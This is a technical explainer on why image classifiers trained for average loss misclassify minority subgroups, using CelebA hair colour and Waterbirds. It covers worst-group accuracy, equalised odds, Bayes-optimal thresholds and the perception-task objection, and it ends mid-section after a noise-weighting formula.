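# Why classifiers trained for average accuracy can misclassify a minority subgroup, with examples from image classification

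## Average-loss training, subgroups and two standard image datasets

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "blond" or "dark-haired". Most are now neural networks, which developers train on a large set of labelled images by adjusting the network until its average error over that set is small. A network trained this way can classify nearly everyone correctly and still repeatedly misclassify one kind of person. The usual example is a hair-colour classifier that labels blond men as dark-haired. Its training images contain few blond men, and most of the blond people in them are women, so the network can learn to use features that indicate gender to predict hair colour. Researchers call the problem "spurious correlation" or "shortcut learning", and also study it under the name "group robustness". It becomes a matter of fairness when the people affected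 share a gender, age or ethnicity.

### Training by average loss

A training set consists of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label. With two classes it is convenient to write the labels as +1 (say, blond) and −1 (not blond). The network turns an image x into a single number, the score f(x), and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The images with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary. The score depends on the network's parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers written θ. A loss function ℓ measures how badly a score fits the label, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training set:

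L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

"Empirical" means that this average covers the available examples, which stand in for all the images the classifier might later be used on. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) call ERM the standard training procedure. Every image has the same weight, 1/n, regardless of who is in it.

For two classes the common choice of ℓ is the logistic loss, which Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes out for a neural network as

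ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))

The product y·f(x) in the exponent is the margin. It is positive when the network classifies the image correctly and negative when it misclassifies it, and its size grows with the score's distance from zero. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) call it the signed training margin in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. The logistic loss depends only on the margin. It is about 3.05 at a margin of −3, 0.69 at 0, and 0.05 at +3. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger margin still lowers it slightly on an image the network already classifies correctly. Many papers use the term cross-entropy instead, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This is the same function when there are two classes and the probability is computed from the score in the usual way.

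Gradient descent is the method that lowers the average. It starts from some initial parameters, computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which is the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇L(θₜ)

Here η is the step size. In practice, developers use the stochastic version, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of images at each step. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 for their image classifiers. The loss is an average over images, so the gradient is too, but the images do not contribute equally to it. The logistic loss scales each image's contribution by 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.95 at a margin of −3 and 0.05 at a margin of +3. Images that the network gets wrong therefore influence the next step much more than images it gets right by a wide margin.

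It helps to think of the network in two parts. All the layers up to the last one turn the image into a list of numbers h(x), the representation. The last layer then multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w · h(x) + b

ResNet-50, which Sagawa and colleagues trained on both datasets described below, represents each image as 2,048 numbers. It has about 23.5 million parameters, only a few thousand of which are in the last layer. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, retrain the last layer while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Either part can cause a classifier to fail. The representation may contain no usable information about hair, or it may contain plenty but the last layer may give it too little weight. Most experiments on these datasets start with a pretrained network,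 which has already learned a representation from a large general collection of photographs such as ImageNet, and then continue training it on the new task.

### Two rules for one training set

ResNet-50 has far more parameters than either dataset has images. Researchers call a network overparameterised when it is large enough to fit every training example. Many settings of such a network's parameters achieve this fit. They can give quite different answers on new images, and the training loss does little to distinguish them. Inductive bias is whatever leads a training method to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. It can come from the network's design, its initial parameters or the training algorithm.

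*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy example. Each training image shows either a star or a moon. Every star is in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon is in the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape sorts the images perfectly, and so does a rule based on position. More images of the same kind would not help to choose between the two, because both rules would be right on those as well. Only an image that breaks the pattern, such as a star in the top left, tells them apart. A person would go by shape, but the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained, a small one in which every unit connects to every pixel, learned the position rule. They add that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, rules out this shortcut. The rule a network learns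 can therefore depend on its design as well as on the images and labels.

The training algorithm has its own bias, which is known exactly for simple models. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If one choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, infinitely many others usually do too. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the weights towards the solution whose smallest margin is as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. This preference is not written into the loss formula, and Soudry and colleagues note that a different optimiser, such as the widely used Adam, changes it. For networks used in practice, such as ResNet, Vardi's survey describes the bias as "currently not well-understood",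 and much of the work on misclassified subgroups has been experimental for that reason.

### Core features, spurious attributes and subgroups

In the toy example, shape determines whether an object is a star, and position is only correlated with the label. In the literature on image classifiers, a core feature is the part of the input that defines the label, such as the hair in a hair-colour task or the bird in a bird-classification task. A spurious attribute is a property that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it. Despite the name, such an attribute can be very informative about the training labels, which is why a network might use it. Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task. Gender, for example, is spurious when the label is hair colour but is the label itself in a gender classifier.

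A sensitive attribute is a property of people, such as gender, age or ethnicity, for which unequal treatment is a concern. In the hair-colour task, gender is both the sensitive attribute and the spurious one. The water behind a duck is spurious but not sensitive, and a person's age is sensitive even in a dataset where it has no connection with the label.

Each combination of label and attribute value defines a subgroup, which most papers just call a "group". Two labels and two attribute values give four subgroups, one of which is blond men. The majority subgroups are those in which the attribute and label are paired as usual, and the rest are minority subgroups. Usage varies somewhat, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), for instance, defines the minority as the smaller subgroup within each class.

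Two image datasets dominate the experiments, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still lists both as widely used benchmarks. The counts below come from LaBonte and colleagues, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same counts for the face dataset.

| Dataset | Subgroup | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
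| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

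### CelebA hair colour

CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). A professional labelling company marked each photograph for forty attributes, such as eyeglasses and double chins. Sagawa and colleagues used the collection to test for subgroup errors, with "Blond_Hair" as the label and "Male" as the spurious attribute. The training set has 162,770 images. Some papers call the non-blond class "dark", but it includes everyone not marked as blond, even people with grey hair or no hair.

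About 94% of the blond people in these images are women, while the non-blond people are split almost evenly, with slightly more women than men. Only 2% of the men are blond, so a male face is strong evidence against blond hair. A female face is much weaker evidence for it, since only 24% of the women are blond. Non-blond women, who don't fit the association of "female" with "blond", are the largest subgroup. LaBonte and colleagues therefore treat blond men as the only small minority subgroup in CelebA. Images of blond men together have a weight of 0.85% in the average that ERM minimises.

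CelebA also has fewer distinct blond men than images of them, because it contains around twenty photographs per person. Its training set comes from the first eight thousand people in the collection. At twenty photographs each, seventy men could account for all 1,387 training images of blond men, and nine could account for the 180 in the test set. The real numbers are probably higher, since a man may not be blond in every photograph.

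### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which has 11,788 photographs, each with a pixel-level outline of the bird. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto photographs of water (oceans and natural lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The remaining 5% of each, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are the two minority subgroups.

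In the validation set (used to choose training settings) and the test set, unlike the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The dataset is so small that a 5% share would leave too few images to measure accuracy on the rare subgroups. Because of this balancing, a plain average over the test set would reflect a different mix of subgroups from the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each subgroup's test accuracy by its share of the training set.

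*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the four correct subgroup sizes in the wrong order, giving 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. The whole bird collection has fewer waterbirds than that. The dataset itself also mislabels two of its two hundred species, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, as waterbirds. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), this happened because the original script searched for the letters "tern" anywhere in a species name and found them in "Western". Most papers, including LaBonte and colleagues', use the uncorrected labels to keep their results comparable.

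In Waterbirds, the experimenter can set the correlation between bird and background because the two come from separate photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, built versions in which the background matches the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, and another in which every bird stands on plain grey. If a network trained on the 95% version makes errors that a network trained on the 50% version does not, the link between bird and background is the likely cause. The same comparison is much harder with CelebA. Researchers can't produce more photographs of blond male celebrities on demand, or remove gender from a face and leave the rest unchanged, since it shows in the jaw, the make-up, the beard and often the hair itself. Blond men may also differ from the other subgroups in ways that nobody has recorded.

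## How a high average hides a failing subgroup

A classifier's average accuracy A is a weighted sum. Each subgroup g contributes its own accuracy a_g, multiplied by its share p_g of the images:

A = Σ_g p_g · a_g

With the subgroup shares of the CelebA training set, this becomes

A = 0.440 · a(non-blond women) + 0.411 · a(non-blond men) + 0.141 · a(blond women) + 0.0085 · a(blond men)

The last term is at most 0.85 percentage points, so a classifier that misclassified every blond man and nobody else would have an average accuracy of 99.15%. In Waterbirds, the two minority subgroups together make up 5% of the training images, so a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of them while misclassifying every bird in both subgroups.

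The training loss splits by subgroup in the same way, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, give this as the reason ERM does well on average but poorly on minorities. But the loss on a single image has no upper limit, so a small subgroup can count for more in the loss than in the accuracy. Suppose every blond man has a margin of −3 and everyone else has a margin of +3. Blond men account for 0.85% of the images but about 35% of the total loss, so training can still lower the loss by correcting them, even though doing so would barely raise average accuracy.

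Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Just Train Twice*, report the accuracy of an ERM-trained network in each CelebA subgroup. Its average was 95.6%. Multiplying the four error rates by the number of test images in each subgroup gives the approximate number of mistakes:

| Subgroup | Accuracy | Test images | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 95.1% | 9,767 | 479 | 53% |
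| Non-blond men | 99.3% | 7,535 | 53 | 6% |
| Blond women | 89.1% | 2,480 | 270 | 30% |
| Blond men | 47.2% | 180 | 95 | 11% |

The network misclassified more than half of the blond men. Its average accuracy on the test set would have been 95.1% if it had got all of them wrong and 96.0% if it had got all of them right. An average in that range therefore can't show how often the network misclassifies blond men.

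### Checks that miss the error

Measuring accuracy separately for men and women still hides a failure on blond men, because they are a small minority among men too. The CelebA training set contains 68,261 images of men, and 66,874 of them show men who are not blond. A model that labeled every man "not blond" would be right on 98.0% of these 68,261 images.

The network of Liu and colleagues is a real example of this. By the counts above, it correctly classified 98.1% of the men in the test set and 93.9% of the women. Someone who compared only these two figures would conclude that the classifier works better for men, and might look for a problem in how it classifies women.

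Splitting the test set by hair colour instead gives an accuracy of 96.9% for non-blond people and 86.3% for blond people, which points to a weakness on blond hair. But 93% of the blond people in the test set are women, so the 86.3% mostly reflects accuracy on blond women and hides that the error rate for blond men is almost five times the rate for blond women.

Looking through the misclassified images is not much better, since only about one error in ten involves a blond man. Liu and colleagues found a similar proportion in the training set when they trained a network by ERM, the first step of their method, and collected every image it misclassified. The network misclassified 94.7% of the blond men, but they accounted for only 9.4% of its errors. The failure becomes obvious only when someone splits the images by hair colour and gender at once.

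### Worst-group accuracy and equalised odds

Most papers on the subject report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any subgroup:

worst-group accuracy = min_g a_g

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the equivalent worst-group error, the highest error rate in any subgroup. Neither formula includes the shares p_g, so a subgroup of 180 images counts as much as one of 9,767. The network in the table above has a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%.

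Research on fairness more often compares people who have the same true label but differ in the sensitive attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced a criterion of this kind called equalised odds. A classifier satisfies it if, among people with the same true label, its prediction is independent of the attribute. In the hair-colour task this means two equations:

P(predicted blond | blond man) = P(predicted blond | blond woman)

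P(predicted blond | non-blond man) = P(predicted blond | non-blond woman)

The first equation compares true-positive rates and the second compares false-positive rates. A weaker criterion, equality of opportunity, requires only the first to hold, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains. Demographic parity is a different criterion, which requires the classifier to label equal shares of men and women as blond. A perfect hair-colour classifier would always satisfy equalised odds, but it would violate demographic parity on CelebA because blond hair is much more common among the women in the dataset than among the men.

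The network of Liu and colleagues satisfies neither equation. Its true-positive rate is 89.1% for women and 47.2% for men, so it misses blond hair far more often on men. Its false-positive rate is 4.9% for women and 0.7% for men, so it wrongly reports blond hair seven times as often on women. We would expect both differences if a female face raised the score for "blond" and a male face lowered it. If the network were simply inaccurate at recognising blond hair, it would miss it about equally often on women and men.

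Worst-group accuracy and equalised odds can disagree, because worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, while equalised odds compares error rates between groups. A classifier that never predicts "blond" satisfies equalised odds exactly, since its true and false positive rates are zero for both men and women. Its average accuracy would be 85.1% in the training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Conversely, a classifier that is right on 90% of blond men and 99% of blond women could have good worst-group accuracy, but the gap between the genders would violate equalised odds.

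Both measures need test images labelled for the attribute, and they detect only failures related to it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* that the attribute people choose to annotate may not be the one a network relies on. A hair-colour classifier could do well in all four CelebA subgroups and still fail on, say, blond people wearing hats.

### ERM results from 2019

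Much of the later work starts from measurements that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. They trained ResNet-50 by ERM on both datasets as a baseline for group distributionally robust optimisation, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-off subgroup instead of the average. They used three training regimes:

| Training regime | Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy |
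|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 99.9% |
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 37.8% | 40.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 25.0% | 14.2% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 6.7% | 7.1% |

In the standard regime, Sagawa and colleagues trained the networks for 50 passes over CelebA and 300 over Waterbirds, long enough to fit nearly every training image. The loss included a penalty, λ‖θ‖², which grows with the size of the network's parameters, with λ set to 0.0001. In the second regime, they raised λ to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds, and the networks could no longer fit all the training images. In the early-stopping regime, they ended training after a single pass.

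Under standard training, the CelebA network's worst-group accuracy was 99.9% on the training images but 41.1% on new images. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the problem in this regime is poor generalisation, since what the network learned from its training images of blond men did not carry over to other blond men. Checking every subgroup's accuracy on the training images would not have revealed the failure.

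With the strong penalty, the network already fails on the smallest subgroup in the training set. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 40.4% in training and fell only slightly, to 37.8%, in testing. The network could not fit every training image, and ERM produced a better average by allowing errors in the smallest subgroup. Worst-group accuracy was even lower with early stopping. On Waterbirds, the network had 93.8% average and 6.7% worst-group accuracy, close to the 95.0% and 0% of a rule that uses only the background. On CelebA, early stopping gave higher worst-group accuracy in testing than in training, perhaps because programs often record training accuracy during the pass through the data, while the network is still improving.

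The network therefore does poorly on new images of blond men whether or not it has fitted the ones in its training set, and an explanation has to cover both cases. If the network got most of the blond men wrong in training, its errors can't come from having memorised them individually. Nor can a lack of capacity explain the errors of a network that classified all of them correctly in training.

Average accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing among these regimes. On CelebA, the strong penalty gave the highest average but a lower worst-group accuracy than standard training. The averages differ by at most 1.2 points, while the worst-group accuracies differ by 16. Choosing the settings by worst-group accuracy helps only a little. In a wider search, Sagawa and colleagues picked the ERM network with the best worst-group validation accuracy for each dataset, but worst-group test accuracy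 was still only 47.8% on CelebA and 63.7% on Waterbirds.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends heavily on whether the groups are weighted by their shares of the training set or of the test set. Liu and colleagues' network correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Weighted by the training shares, these figures average 97.3%, which is the average they report. Weighted by the test shares, they average 85.9%. Worst-group accuracy is 72.6% either way. CelebA's average needs no such reweighting, since blond men make up 0.85% of its training set and 0.90% of its test set.

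### Baselines from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report similar results for ERM, but some of their numbers repeat earlier ones. *Let Samples Speak* and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* both list 95.6% and 47.2% for ResNet-50 on CelebA, the same figures that Liu and colleagues reported. According to the 2026 paper, its figure for each competing method is the better of the published result and its own reproduction.

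Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, trained their own baseline using the settings of Sagawa and colleagues. Over three runs, ResNet-50 averaged 95.5% on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 44.6%. On Waterbirds the figures were 90.8% and 73.2%. The Waterbirds average is well below the 97.3% of Liu and colleagues, but the worst-group accuracy is almost the same. The difference in averages may therefore come from how they were weighted rather than from the network.

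The problem also occurs in a newer kind of network, the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* also reports ERM results for one such network, ViT-B/16. On CelebA, its average accuracy was 96.2%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but its accuracy on the worst subgroup was only 39.7%. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy was 92.9% and its worst-subgroup accuracy was 79.0%.

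Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, kept the representations of four pretrained networks fixed and trained only a last layer by ERM. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across the four networks and two datasets. When they trained all of ResNet-50 on CelebA instead, worst-group accuracy was 39.6%. These figures are not directly comparable with the others because they used a deliberately simple training procedure and their own pooled evaluation set.

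The same paper shows that an average can also mislead when a classifier reports its own uncertainty. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and the sets are built to contain the true label at a stated rate, here 90%. With one of the four networks, the sets contained the true label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. The method's guarantee applies to the images as a whole, so this gap does not break it. Octadion and colleagues raised the figure for the worst subgroup to about 85% by setting a separate threshold for each subgroup, without retraining the network.

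Whether a network fails on a rare subgroup depends on what it has to predict and which cues it can use, as well as on the number of examples. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) attributes the failure on CelebA to subgroup size alone. It says that only 0.85% of the training images show blond men, and "as a result" predictors learn to treat "male" as a sign of hair that is not blond. A small share means that errors on the subgroup barely lower the average accuracy, but it does not by itself make the network fail. Li and colleagues' 2026 paper also reports an ERM network trained on CelebA with the roles exchanged, so that gender was the label and blond hair the attribute. The four subgroups are the same, and blond men are just as rare, but this network had an average accuracy of 98.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%, so it classified at least 87.2% of the blond men correctly.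 The same experiment in *Let Samples Speak* gave 98.6% and 90.6%.

### How precisely a small subgroup can be measured

Worst-group accuracy has a practical drawback: it often rests on very few images. If a subgroup has n independent test images and the classifier's accuracy on it is a, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(a · (1 − a) / n)

The 47.8% accuracy on the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set has a standard error of 3.7 points, as Sagawa and colleagues report, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 40% to 55%. The average accuracy, measured on 19,962 images, has a standard error of about 0.15 points. Waterbirds allows a more precise subgroup estimate because its test set is balanced. It has 642 waterbirds on land, so the standard error at 60% accuracy is 1.9 points. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain only about 67 of them,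 and the standard error would be 6 points.

These errors are far too small to cast doubt on the failure, since blond men are more than 40 points below the next subgroup. But they are large enough that different papers' CelebA results of 41.1%, 44.6% and 47.8% are all compatible with the same underlying accuracy. Most papers use the same 180 photographs, so the choice of photographs affects them alike, but training runs also vary. Luo and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.3 points for their CelebA result, which covers only the variation between their three runs on the same test images, not how accuracy would change with photographs of other blond men.

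The true uncertainty is probably larger than 3.7 points, because the formula assumes the images are independent. CelebA contains many photographs of each person, and a network that misclassifies one photograph of a man is likely to misclassify others of him. In an extreme case, if the 180 photographs showed only thirty men and the network classified each man's photographs either all correctly or all incorrectly, the standard error would be about 9 points.

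Taking the minimum also biases worst-group accuracy downward. Even if a classifier were equally accurate in all four subgroups, the measured accuracies would differ by chance, and worst-group accuracy would be the lowest of them. Octadion and colleagues calculate that the lowest of four equally noisy estimates falls about one standard error below the true value on average. The bias is negligible for ERM on CelebA because accuracy is so much lower for blond men than for the other subgroups. It is larger when subgroups have nearly equal accuracies, as the two minority subgroups of Waterbirds do, or when a training method has brought all four accuracies close together.

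## Explanation one: the attribute carries real information about the label

In CelebA, a photograph of a man is much less likely to show blond hair than a photograph of a woman. Hair color is sometimes hard to judge because the hair is in shadow, under a hat, or between blond and light brown. Gender is then useful evidence, and a classifier that uses it makes fewer mistakes on average than one that ignores it. According to the first explanation, ERM is therefore working as intended. It seeks the classifier with the lowest average loss, and when the core feature is noisy or partly hidden, that classifier uses the attribute. Doing so leads to errors on blond men but makes the classifier right more often about everyone else.

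A Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest possible average error in a population. It assigns each image the label that is most probable given everything visible in the image.

### The hair-colour task by Bayes' rule

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' rule to split the probability of a label into three factors: one for the core feature, one for the attribute, and one for how common the label is. For two classes the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

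odds of blond = (odds before seeing the image) × (evidence from gender) × (evidence from hair)

Each piece of evidence is expressed as a ratio of how common an observation is among blond people to how common it is among everyone else. In the CelebA training set, the starting odds are 5.7 to 1 against blond. Seeing a woman multiplies the odds of blond by 1.8, and seeing a man multiplies them by 0.12. Before anyone looks at the hair, the odds against blond are 3.1 to 1 for a woman and 48 to 1 for a man.

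Now suppose the hair looks fairly blond, which favours the label "blond" by 10 to 1. For a woman, the odds become 10 to 3.1 in favour of blond, a probability of 76%. For a man, they become 10 to 48, a probability of 17%. In this population, the better prediction is "blond" for the woman and "not blond" for the man, even though their hair looks the same.

| Hair evidence for blond | Probability of blond, woman | Probability of blond, man | Probability of blond, gender ignored |
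|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 24% | 2% | 15% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 17% | 64% |
| 100 to 1 | 97% | 67% | 95% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.7% | 95% | 99.4% |

Before the classifier considers the hair, the odds are against blond for both genders, so it mostly labels doubtful images "not blond", the larger class. The network from *Just Train Twice* shows the same pattern, with an error rate more than twice as high for blond women as for non-blond women. The table assumes that hair of a given appearance is equally strong evidence for men and women, which may not be quite true, since men's hair is often shorter and shows less of its colour.

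Gender alone is a poor guide to hair colour in CelebA. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is right on 55% of the training images, while "nobody is blond" is right on 85%. *Complexity Matters* (2024) gives a formula for a model that sees only the attribute. If the attribute agrees with the label in a share λ of the examples, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the score has size log(λ/(1−λ)). For Waterbirds, with λ = 0.95, this is 2.94. In CelebA, the corresponding log-odds of blond are −1.14 for women and −3.88 for men. Both are negative, so the best rule based on gender alone is to call nobody blond.

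A hair-colour classifier therefore can't replace hair with gender and still reach 95% accuracy. Gender instead shifts the threshold for predicting blond: the evidence from hair must favour blond by more than 3.1 to 1 for a woman and by more than 48 to 1 for a man. In Waterbirds, by contrast, predicting from the background alone gives 95% accuracy, compared with 77% for calling every bird a landbird.

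### Comparing the ideal classifier with real networks

Theoretical papers often represent the features as numbers with Gaussian noise, including *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026). A simple version of such a model shows how many blond men an ideal classifier would get wrong. Suppose the image gives one number for how blond the hair looks. It follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the averages of the two classes are a distance d apart. Gender is always visible. If O is the odds against blond for a person's gender, the Bayes-optimal classifier has these accuracies:

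accuracy on blond people = Φ(d/2 − ln(O)/d)

accuracy on non-blond people = Φ(d/2 + ln(O)/d)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Setting d to 2.8 gives an average accuracy of 95.7%, almost the same as the 95.6% of the network in *Just Train Twice*. The accuracies in the four subgroups then follow from the training counts:

| Subgroup | Ideal classifier using hair only | Ideal classifier using hair and gender | Measured network |
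|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 97.8% | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Non-blond men | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Blond women | 78.2% | 84.0% | 89.1% |
| Blond men | 78.2% | 50.6% | 47.2% |
| Average | 94.9% | 95.7% | 95.6% |

Using gender raises average accuracy by less than one point and lowers accuracy on blond men by 28 points. These results are close to the real network's.

The same model accounts for the network that predicted gender, with blond hair as the attribute. Gender is easier to see, so the average accuracy of 98.6% requires a larger d, about 4.3. A blond person is 16.5 times as likely to be a woman as a man, but these odds matter little when the visual evidence is so clear, and the ideal classifier is right on about 94% of blond men. The worst-group accuracies in the two published experiments were 87.2% and 90.6%.

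This explanation fits Waterbirds much less well. The training set has 62 landbirds for every waterbird on land backgrounds, but only 5.7 waterbirds for every landbird on water. An ideal classifier with an average accuracy of 97.3% would correctly classify about 32% of waterbirds on land and 69% of landbirds on water. The measured figures were 72.6% and 73.3%. The close match on CelebA might therefore be partly luck, and even if it isn't, other causes could shift the threshold for men by a similar amount.

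### What average-optimal training implies for groups

In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) studied noisy features in linear regression, where the target is a number instead of a class. If a model is given the true features, the best prediction does not depend on how those features are distributed in each group, but if the features are noisy, it does. An exam score, for instance, is a noisy measure of what a student knows, so the best estimate lies between the student's score and the average for similar students. If the model is also given the student's group, it moves the estimate towards that group's average, and two students with the same score receive different predictions. Khani and Liang proved that this shift grows with the noise. It remains with infinite data, even if the noise is the same for everyone.

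No single rule is best for both the majority and the minority. In the Gaussian model of *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), the core and spurious features have strengths μ_c and μ_s. The best weights on these features are proportional to μ_c and μ_s for examples that follow the usual pattern, and to μ_c and −μ_s for examples that break it. Minimising the average error favours the first set of weights because more examples follow the pattern.

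The result can still be fair in one sense. A classifier is calibrated for a group if its probabilities are correct there, so that among the men to whom it gives a 17% chance of being blond, 17% are blond. It then calls all of these men "not blond", and is wrong about every blond man among them. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that any classifier whose loss is close to the lowest achievable one must be nearly calibrated for each group. They also proved that such a classifier generally violates equalised odds. Among people with the same label, the average gap between a group's mean score and the overall mean score is at least

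C · Q

apart from a correction that vanishes as the loss approaches its minimum. Q is the average distance between a group's rate of positive labels and the overall rate. For men and women in CelebA it is about 0.11. C is the share of the variation in the label that nothing in the input can explain. If the hair settles every label, then C is zero and the bound disappears. Earlier theorems, which *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends, had already shown that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when the groups have different rates, except in cases such as perfect prediction.

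How close real networks come to calibration depends on the data. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) found that small neural networks trained by ERM on tables of personal or financial data were already so well calibrated in every group that correcting their predictions did not help. Correction sometimes helped large image and language models, which suggests that they can be further from the ideal that Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt describe.

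### The objection from perception tasks

All of these results assume that the core feature leaves some doubt about the label. In many image tasks there should be almost none. An annotator decided whether each CelebA photograph showed blond hair by looking at the hair, and the bird in a Waterbirds image is a waterbird whatever the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call these perception tasks. If the hair always determines the label, its evidence is infinitely strong and outweighs odds as high as 48 to 1. The Bayes-optimal classifier then ignores gender and classifies every blond man correctly.

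Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, make the same objection. They write that explanations based on a partly informative core feature "fall apart" when the feature is fully predictive, and give Waterbirds and CelebA as examples. To show that ERM can still fail, they built a task from handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They represented each digit with enough numbers for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly, and added one more number that was only correlated with the class. When they reversed this correlation in the test set, the classifier did worse the stronger the correlation had been in training.

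Puli and colleagues ran an even simpler test. Each example consisted of 300 numbers. One was the label itself, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples using the logistic loss, then tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier was right on every training example but on fewer than 40% of the test examples. The number that equaled the label was enough to classify every example correctly, so the shortcut added no information. Both teams attribute such failures partly to gradient descent's tendency to find large-margin solutions on data of this kind.

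Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues from 2019 support the same conclusion. If the hair evidence were noisy, an ideal classifier would misclassify about half of the blond men in both the training and test sets. Their CelebA network did roughly that when trained with a strong penalty. But under standard training, it correctly classified nearly all of the blond men in its training set and still failed on new ones, which a classifier that simply weighed noisy hair evidence against gender would not do.

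### How noisy are real images and labels?

A defender of the first explanation can reply that no real dataset is a pure perception task, because coloured lighting and hats can obscure hair colour and people disagree about what counts as blond. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that some of CelebA's labels are inaccurate. Difficult images also seem to cause many of the errors. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), 3,839 images near a network's decision boundary made up 2.4% of the CelebA training set but 55% of the network's training errors. Many of these images may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

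Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out how much noise matters. In their model the label is a number. The core feature predicts it with an error of variance η²_core, and the spurious feature measures it with an error of variance η²_spu. With infinite data, the lowest training loss comes from giving the core feature this share of the weight:

α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

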